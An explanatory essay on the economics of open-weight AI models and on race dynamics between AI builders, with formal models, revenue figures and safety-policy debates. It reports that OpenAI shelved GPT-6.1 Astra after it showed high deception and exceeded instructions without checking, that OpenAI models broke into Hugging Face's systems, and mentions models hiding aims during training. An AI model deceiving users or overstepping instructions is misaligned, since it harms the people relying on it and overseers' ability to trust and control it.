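Nvidia's motive for giving models away may be getting stronger. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, partly by designing their own, so people who run open models could become its main customers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia can offer its own models cheaply for the same reason, which puts pressure on Anthropic's prices.

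Many supporters of NVIDIA's July 2026 letter on open weights publish no major model. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 200 backers, including cloud companies and businesses that simply use AI. One is Replit, which makes a tool for building software with AI. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he would welcome. OpenAI also signed, although it sells closed models. Forlini suspects it fears having a government decide which models companies may offer.

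In July 2026 Meta challenged its rivals' prices without relying on open weights. It launched a cheap closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, and Zuckerberg called other laboratories' pricing "very extreme", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Advertising lets Meta sell AI at a loss, but only up to a point. In August, Ifeng's *A 6,500-word manifesto* (2026) reported that spending on AI infrastructure had cut Meta's free cash flow by 91%.

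### Harvest, Defend or Dominate

A builder that sells access to its model takes a risk by being open, because what it publishes can also help customers move to a competitor. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse this choice with a mathematical model, which they revised in November 2026. It has three companies: an established builder, a rival builder, and a customer that turns an AI model into an app. They act over two periods:

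1. The established builder sets a high or a low fee for each unit of use. It also chooses its openness, η₁, which covers everything that makes its AI model easier to adapt, such as weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. Even a closed service can therefore be somewhat open.
2. The customer decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the AI model. More effort makes a better app, which people use more.
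3. In the second period, the rival offers an equally good AI model at the low fee. The customer stays or switches, and then adapts its app again with effort Q₂.

The customer's costs are:

first period: c × Q₁² / (1 + η₁)

second period, if it stays: c × Q₂² / [(1 + k × Q₁)(1 + η₂)]

second period, if it switches: c × Q₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Here c is the basic cost of adaptation, and k measures how much experience with the first AI model helps the customer keep using it. In the second period, both builders charge the low fee and choose the same maximum openness, η₂, because they face no later competition.

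The established builder's earlier openness, η₁, reduces the cost of switching because the customer can reuse public knowledge and tools. For example, DeepSeek built one of its distilled models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so a company with software for fine-tuning Qwen could reuse much of it with DeepSeek's model. The customer stays if k × Q₁ is at least η₁, that is, if its private experience is worth at least as much as the public knowledge it could take to the rival.

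This leaves the established builder with three strategies worth considering. Xu and colleagues call them:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, be fully open, and let the customer go in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee, but restrict openness enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee so that the customer gains a lot of experience, which allows more openness without losing it.

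In one of their examples, the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1 and maximum openness is 1.5. The builder's total profit then depends on k as follows:

| Value of experience (k) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
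| 0.26 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 1.41 |

The builder's openness falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. When experience is worth little, the builder would have to be very secretive to keep the customer, so it does better to earn what it can now. At a value of 0.20, it does better to keep the customer by withholding most of what would help the rival. At 0.26, experience ties the customer to the builder so strongly that the builder can publish nearly everything again.

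### When compulsory openness backfires

Suppose a government requires full openness when k is 0.26. The builder can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to hold its fee down in the hope of later sales, and it raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer's effort in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, even though the AI model is easier to adapt. In the second period, the customer switches to the rival and its effort rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1.

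Welfare, meaning the three companies' profits plus the benefit to the app's users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". The trap is a real possibility, but in this example it occurs only in a narrow range of k. The same rule raises welfare by 6% when k is 0.25 and lowers it only when k is above about 0.257, and the analysis stops at 0.267.

The result also depends on several assumptions. The customer considers only its immediate profit when deciding how much to adapt the AI model, and none of its private experience carries over to the rival's model. If some does, the trap can disappear. The two models are equally good, and nobody invests in better ones, so the analysis cannot test Ball's claim that open release discourages investment.

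The analysis assumes that the customer always rents from the builder. Its most important omission for open weights is that the customer can run downloaded weights itself or rent them from another host. With those options available, a builder could hardly publish everything and still charge five times the low fee, as Harvest requires. The analysis also leaves out income from chips, advertising and other products, which is why some companies publish models.

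The calculation leaves out the harm from misuse. If a fraud gang uses the app, the calculation counts the gang's use as a benefit but omits its victims' losses. Xu and colleagues say that a full evaluation of an openness rule would have to include safety. Their theory can help predict how builders set prices, but it can't show whether publishing a dangerous model is good for society.

### Older models open, newest models closed

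A builder's policy on giving models away can change quickly, as Meta's has since 2025. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta reorganised its AI laboratories and paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained test answers. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

On August 10, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under a standard permissive licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). In early September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of its newest large model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October, it announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Meta cited security and performance as its reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse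 Spark Open*, 2026).

A few days after announcing Muse Wonder, Meta published Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which was no longer Meta's newest model. He ranks it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which people could already download. Meta therefore gave away a model that had free competitors and kept Muse Wonder, which it could charge more for.

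OpenAI has done much the same, publishing gpt-oss in August 2025 while keeping its flagship models closed. Once free rival models match an older model, its builder gives up little revenue by publishing it and may win over developers. Xu and colleagues can't represent this strategy because each builder in their analysis has only one AI model. They mention Meta and OpenAI only to show that openness is a choice, and warn that one can't tell from a company's prices and releases which of the analysis's three strategies it follows.

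Moonshot published its best model, Kimi K3, but tried to keep some of the income from it. The licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. In *China's 'Six AI Dragons' Earn Only 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's Revenue*, Zhang Yaqi cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3-related services. Zhang adds that the law has not settled who, if anyone, owns the copyright in a model's weights, so Moonshot might struggle to enforce such a claim.

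Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has a similar rule for companies with revenue above $20 million a month. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence's conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Such a licence can still bring in money, because a few large cloud companies handle much of the business and have reputations to protect.

### Who gets paid when a model is free

The case of GLM-5.3 Flash shows how quickly other hosts can take over. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, put this model on the marketplace OpenRouter on August 26, 2026, at half price, and published the weights the same day. Other companies were offering it within hours. Zhang Yaqi, summarising a report by Epoch AI, describes what followed:

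- After one day, Z.ai had 12 competitors selling its own model. By September 15 it had 26, and eight of them charged less than it did.
- Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days.
- Its daily volume there fell by 70%, although total use of the model grew by 17%.

Z.ai's loss is good evidence that open weights make it hard to charge more than other hosts. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so customers elsewhere may be less likely to leave. Z.ai might also have attracted fewer users if it had kept the model closed. Across all its customers, Z.ai earned more from API sales in August than in the whole first half of the year, according to *From $4 Billion to $13 Billion* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

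Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. DeepSeek uses most of its computers for training, but it runs its models very efficiently and still earns a good profit on this income. Its gross margin on V4 models, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 70% to 80%.

Much of the rest goes to hosts. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), according to Cynthia Zhang, an investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). That is about as much as Moonshot earns. Free models can therefore make money for companies that did not pay to train them.

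### Revenue and prices in late 2026

In September 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated builders' annualised revenue. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives these figures:

| Builder | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
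| Moonshot AI | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

These estimates are rough. Epoch's figure for DeepSeek, which Zhang Yaqi reports, is about $1 billion, twice Rhodium's. But no plausible correction would close the gap between the American and Chinese builders.

The Chinese builders' annualised revenue grew fast from a low base, rising from $4 billion in December 2025 to nearly $13 billion in August 2026 by Huxiu's count, which is higher than Rhodium's. More than $2 billion came from abroad. MiniMax earned about 61% of its revenue overseas and Z.ai about 40%, while Moonshot earned more overseas than in China. So builders can release models openly and still sell to foreign customers, though these figures don't measure how many of those customers came because the weights were public.

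Open models are often cheaper than closed ones, but not always by much. In July, the investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices for a typical mix of input and output and found that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. Cynthia Zhang told Yicai Global that a leading American model is usually very profitable for only about six months before its price begins to fall. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up, but newer closed models also arrive within six months.

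Closed builders' revenue has not collapsed as free alternatives have improved. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion to $65 billion within months, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Some customers have complained about cost. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Yet businesses kept paying premium prices, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in the summer.

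One reason is the kind of experience Xu and colleagues describe. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead in test scores loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that switching remains difficult. Companies have built Anthropic's coding tool into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. Some large customers are making the effort anyway. The legal AI company Harvey, for example, is developing its own models from Chinese open ones.

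### How much is due to open weights?

The GLM-5.3 Flash figures isolate one effect of open weights, the builder's loss of sales to rival hosts. The tenfold gap in revenue between American and Chinese builders has several other causes.

Huxiu's *MiniMax Falls Below Its Issue Price* (2026) explains that American builders sell more to software and finance companies, which have high profits and gain a lot from AI. Chinese builders sell mainly to manufacturers and wholesalers, which gain less and are less willing to pay. The article gives gross margins of about 65% for Anthropic, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax, and attributes MiniMax's low margin partly to a price war. DeepSeek also publishes its weights but has a far higher margin, so openness alone cannot explain the low margins at Z.ai and MiniMax.

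Chinese consumers also pay less. MiniMax's apps had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of them paid, similar to ChatGPT's 5%. But its standard video subscription cost as little as 55 yuan (about $8), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. Few people who want a video app would download the weights and run them instead, so open release probably has little to do with the lower price.

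Some prices have risen. Z.ai doubled its average API price in 2026 while use grew more than fortyfold, and DeepSeek raised some prices by three to twelve times without losing much business. Strong demand can therefore outweigh competition from free models, at least for a while. In America, closed builders also compete on price with each other, and Meta's cheapest challenge in July was a closed model. Open weights probably push prices down, especially for older models, but nobody has measured how much of the fall in prices they caused.

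### Would lost revenue hurt safety research?

Closed builders say their sales help pay for AI safety research. Falling prices could quickly shrink that funding. If Anthropic has revenue of $65 billion a year and a gross margin of 65%, about $42 billion remains for staff, research and training. If open models forced it to cut prices by 20% and usage stayed the same, only about $29 billion would remain, or 31% less. Lower prices would probably increase usage, which would make up some of the loss.

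Anthropic could absorb such a loss for some time. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. If revenue fell for several years, it would still have to pay for that compute, and research that brings in no money would be easier to cut.

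Some safety work would probably survive because customers want it. A business will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions. Research on dangers that customers do not notice, such as a model hiding its aims during training, is more likely to lose funding.

Higher revenue would not necessarily protect safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the company's filing plays down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it says it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company in that position could spend every extra dollar on building stronger models. Outsiders would need to see how builders' safety budgets change with their revenue to know whether open competition is reducing funding for safety research.

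Open weights also make some safety research cheaper. For example, tests of how easily people can remove a model's refusals required models that researchers could retrain. Universities and government institutes can continue that work regardless of Anthropic's sales, but it cannot replace a builder's own study of a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

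## Does competition push builders to release sooner?

Competition gives builders a reason to test less and release sooner, since a rival can catch up while they test. The pressure is strongest when the leader is only slightly ahead and each side would hate to see the other win. Publishing code or weights shrinks the lead. It can also make losing less bad, though there is little sign of this between the United States and China. Builders can still resist the pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release the next month.

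### A model of the race

The theory goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so they count against its score:

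score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety, so the losers' precautions do not affect the risk.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

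Every team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses s = μ / (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (e × n − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

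Whenever a formula gives more than 1, s is simply 1.

Suppose two fully hostile teams (e = 1) have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If each team knows neither capability, both choose complete safety, and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, it sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 1.33, so its safety averages 0.67 and the risk is 33%. If each knows both capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1. The winner's safety then averages 0.58, and the risk is 42%.

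The larger a team's lead, the more safety it can keep and still win. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, and both know it. A cuts its safety to 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.2. B could match that score only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain if it won, so B gives up. A wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If A's lead had been 0.8 instead of 0.3, the chance would have been 20%.

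### Rivals, hostility and information

The same formulas give the risk for other races. In this table, capabilities again range from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

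Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' must weigh a certain loss of safety against a small chance that cutting safety will decide the race, while a leader that sees a rival just behind knows it has to cut. The race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's strength than when they know more. But when hostility is low and ability matters little, a race in which teams know everyone's strength can be safer than one in which they know only their own.

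The model behind these percentages assumes one race with one winner, a disaster that hurts everyone equally, and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, so they are not forecasts. A company whose safety work also makes its product more reliable faces a less severe trade-off.

### How openness uses up the lead

Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that such a race becomes closer when builders share their work. If everyone has the same algorithms, builders differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them can get close to the frontier. The leader's margin shrinks, which leaves it less time to work on safety.

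In his example, a builder has an AI that works but needs six more months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. A builder with a year's lead can do this and still be first, but one with a month's lead must either skip the work or lose its lead. By the estimates given earlier, the best open-weight models are usually three to seven months behind closed ones. A builder of closed models that paused for six months would therefore lose most or all of its lead over open-weight models.

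Some safety measures also make a system slower or weaker. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a milder, real case, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. A builder far ahead can accept such a handicap more easily than one whose rivals are level with it.

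A larger field of competitors is also more likely to contain a reckless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns. Probably few of them could afford a frontier training run today. Bostrom was writing mainly about source code and research, but published weights would also spare such a group most of the cost of training.

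OpenAI's founders hoped many AIs would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubted that openness would achieve this, because builders who share code may end up with similar systems with the same flaw. But he saw a benefit in letting outsiders examine a builder's work. A builder gets constant feedback on its AI's capabilities but much less on its safety, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. He therefore favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans, which outsiders can use without getting everything they need to compete.

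### When sharing makes a race safer

Openness can also weaken the motive to race. Bostrom argued that builders have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even when somebody else builds it first. In the race model, this means a lower e, the level of enmity between teams.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by builders to share any enormous profits. A team's expected payoff is:

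payoff = safety × [1/n + (1 − e) × (n − 1)/n]

For the two teams that know everything, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 raises this payoff from 0.29 to 0.58, because disaster becomes less likely and the loser gets something. The calculation overstates the benefit, since it leaves out whatever the winner gives away, but it shows why even selfish competitors might want such a promise.

In the fully informed race, the leader's safety is s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of hostility. Suppose the lead is 0.6 and e is 1, so safety is 0.6. If publishing the leader's work halves the lead and changes nothing else, safety falls to 0.3. If it also halves hostility, safety stays at 0.6. Openness makes this race safer only if it reduces hostility by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

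Releasing a model is most likely to ease competition when rivals mainly want the benefits the leader is sharing, such as cheap medical advice or a better programming tool. It is least likely to do so when they want power over each other. Giving both sides access to the same model does not make an army that fears defeat feel safer, and the army may use the model to catch up. Rivals also need enough compute to turn published work into a competing system, so a release narrows the gap less when the recipients have little compute.

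Bostrom thought that openness might do little harm while advanced AI was still far off, because the information would have spread anyway before the final stage. A builder could then start open and close later, as Sutskever told Musk OpenAI would do. This would avoid much of the danger of openness, but Bostrom pointed out that a builder who can stop sharing at any time has not credibly promised to share the final prize. Such a promise is one of the main reasons for openness.

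He tentatively concluded that openness in the last stages would probably increase the risk to humanity's survival. He added that someone who gives priority to people alive today might still favour it if it brought the benefits sooner, since nearly 1% of the population dies every year.

### Later models disagree about information

More recent work supports the result on the number of teams but casts doubt on the one about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two models from the same year. In the first, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In the second, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can go on racing indefinitely only when the risk is low. When it is high, hidden capabilities make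 it harder for them to hold a slower pace.

The results probably differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) choose once and cannot respond to each other. Firms that move repeatedly can slow down for as long as they see their rival doing the same, but secrecy prevents this. AI builders release several models a year and watch each other closely, so the assumption of repeated moves fits them better. It suggests that builders should tell each other what their systems can do, while *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that they should keep this secret. Neither result is a reason to publish weights, because a builder can share a test score without releasing the model.

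Fudenberg and Koh's other finding, that enough danger stops a race, is also in dispute. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second makes both sides race however large the catastrophe would be. Suppose a rival is about to launch an AI with a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. If a builder holds back, the 30% risk remains and the rival wins. Making the disaster ten times worse would change the builder's decision only if holding back made the rival more likely to hold back too.

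Builders would still rush to some extent without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes three causes of haste: competition, impatience for the benefits, and disregard for the harm a disaster would do to other people. The last two could also affect a monopoly.

### Kimi K3 and the American response

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how quickly people can react when a lead narrows. In blind tests, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 also tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in a broader ranking of written answers. Within hours, Axios concluded that America's lead was "shrinking by the month", but warned that early tests might overstate the model's reliability. Within about a week, some American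 officials were reportedly considering the ban that prompted July's open letter.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that on September 8 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. It is uncertain how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), one American official called it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

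Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American builders' safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.ai had been relying on American models' answers for more than a small saving.

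Since November 19, Washington has required companies to get a licence before giving Chinese developers large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Those data centres had let Chinese developers legally use Nvidia's chips without importing them. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects to go a year or longer between major releases, up from six months, if it loses this access entirely, and that Z.ai's new model could slip into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and American builders as clamping down at the same time.

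Moonshot's delay could leave it further behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot released nothing else for six months, the gap would grow to nine months and average six over that period. If it waited a year, the gap would grow to 15 months and average nine. These figures ignore smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro. The national gap could grow by less, because another Chinese builder may publish in the meantime. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

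Delay may also encourage builders to get more out of smaller models. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

### Can a national lead survive copying?

A rival that downloads a country's AI model can use it, but still needs the compute to train a better one. The country can therefore lose much of its lead in using AI while keeping its lead in building it. Bostrom likewise expected that sharing algorithms would make compute more important.

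Amodei used the same reasoning in his July statement for Anthropic, where he argued that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American models, even with the help of distillation. He therefore wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking machines. His company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but Moonshot's own forecast supports him on the importance of compute.

As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so those who can download a rival country's best public work are mostly Americans. Chinese builders probably learned little about reaching the frontier from Meta's Muse Spark Open, which ranked behind the best Chinese models. The American models they most wanted to copy were closed, which only partly protected those models from distillation.

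A lead of a few months may be enough in some contests. For example, it could let one side find the flaws in another's networks first, or repair its own. It would matter much less in a decades-long contest over economic growth, where Chinese companies could do nearly as well with a slightly older model.

A longer lead makes the world safer only if the leader spends some of it on safety. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled that out: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that if China got ahead, "nothing else matters". On that view, the US should use any months it gains from chip controls to get further ahead. The controls may also increase hostility (e), which could cancel the benefit of a larger lead (Δ) in the formula s = Δ / e.

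Faster development leaves less time for safety research, even if nobody skips a test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before the next one replaces it. Researchers would then know less about safety at every level of capability.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

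Competition does not always keep a builder from slowing down. In 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. On August 18, it said that its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold and that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its rival Anthropic had not promised to wait, and days before OpenAI's statement had said that its own most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

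OpenAI was soon releasing models again, at "breakneck speed" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and two related models followed within weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them.

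This is good evidence that a leading builder can give up a release for safety reasons while its rivals continue. It does not refute the race model, in which leaders take some precautions and take more when the competitive risk is lower. OpenAI risked less than most builders would have, because it had launched a very capable model a few weeks before. The gap was also short. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

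The kind of fault probably mattered as well. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a developer who cuts corners moves faster but risks losing its gains in a setback that harms only itself. The second assumption fits a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions quite well, since customers would blame OpenAI and might leave. A builder has less commercial reason to hold back a model that pleases its customers but gives dangerous help to a few strangers.

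Outside pressure is another possible explanation. OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down, TechSpot reported. Outsiders cannot tell how much the threat influenced the company, or whether it would have cancelled GPT-6.1 without the embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack. They also hear about cancelled launches more often than about tests cut short to meet a deadline.

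OpenAI takes rivals into account in its own rules. In April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", a line that drew criticism in Fortune (2025). One careless release could therefore lower standards at a more careful company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But the post also argues that a builder holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

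Competitive pressure is more dangerous for builders who publish weights, because they cannot withdraw a model they released too early. When Moonshot launched K3 on its hosted service, it had already announced that the weights would follow on July 27. It could have delayed the weights if it had found a serious fault, but doing so would have somewhat damaged its reputation.

### Is "race" the right word?

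*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the objection that no company or country could ever say it had won an AI race, because capabilities will keep improving. If so, the loser of one round can compete in the next, and nobody has to gamble everything on being first. The survey argues that this objection underrates the advantage of having human-level AI when others do not.

The record up to late 2026 better fits the objection that the race has no finishing line. Builders have repeatedly overtaken each other, and companies months behind have stayed in business. But this is weak evidence about a system that could greatly speed up its own improvement, because a short lead in building one might grow instead of shrinking. The pressure to release sooner also remains without a finishing line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low. A builder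 that cuts its testing a little for every release could end up testing very little.

Talk of a race can also help to cause one. Suppose a government gives these values to the four possible outcomes:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 8 | 4 |

Suppose each government values the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 8 if only it races, 4 if both race, and 0 if only it holds back. If p is the chance that its rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. A government that has heard for years that its rival will never stop will put p far lower and race. The rival sees this and does the same, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 10.

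This result depends on racing alone being worth 8. If it were worth 12, a government would race whatever it believed about the other side, and changing how people talk would achieve nothing. That version is the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Which version is more accurate depends on how likely leaders think the winner is to lose control of its own AI, because leaders who take that danger seriously have less reason to want to win alone.

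Bessent spoke as if China's choice were already settled. Xi's call in July for better measures against loss of control is some evidence that it isn't, though speeches are easy to make and China's builders have kept releasing stronger models. Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so each government has less information for judging what the other will do.

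## What can be done before a capability spreads?

Withholding a model helps mainly if people use the time to prepare before anyone can download a similar one. Six months is long enough to repair a serious flaw in well-maintained software, but too short to replace a hospital's old machines or vaccinate a population. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the defenders found flaws much faster than programmers could fix them.

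### Delay or permanent denial

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping models that could help with catastrophic attacks away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. They called this nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. As Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), governments would track advanced chips, builders would guard the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make those models less useful to attackers. For rival states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence in which each power would sabotage another's attempt to dominate through AI.

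Toner agrees that the danger is real but expects the plan to fail. A government that wants to follow the most advanced AI can watch a few companies with enormous data centres. But to prevent misuse, it has to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level of AI capability, such as the ability to help a beginner make smallpox, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year. In the earlier example, a $300 million training run cost about half a million dollars three years later. The government would have to watch ever smaller companies and eventually people with gaming computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because soil contains traces of it.

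Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI models. Governments could more or less enforce nuclear controls because a bomb requires enriched uranium, whereas a model's weights are just files. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner instead treats the preparation window as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She sees two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay wide availability, as builders already do when they keep their newest models closed. The other is to predict the ability earlier, for example through trials that measure how much AI helps beginners in biology. In her view, the buffer for models that help beginners make known pathogens had already begun in early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on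 the cusp" of doing so.

She admits that this may not be enough. Several new threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already publicly available much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also does not expect this approach to help much against AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of only a year or two, which she also favours. The harder cases are dangers that nobody can prepare a defence against in that time.

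### Avoid, defend, remedy

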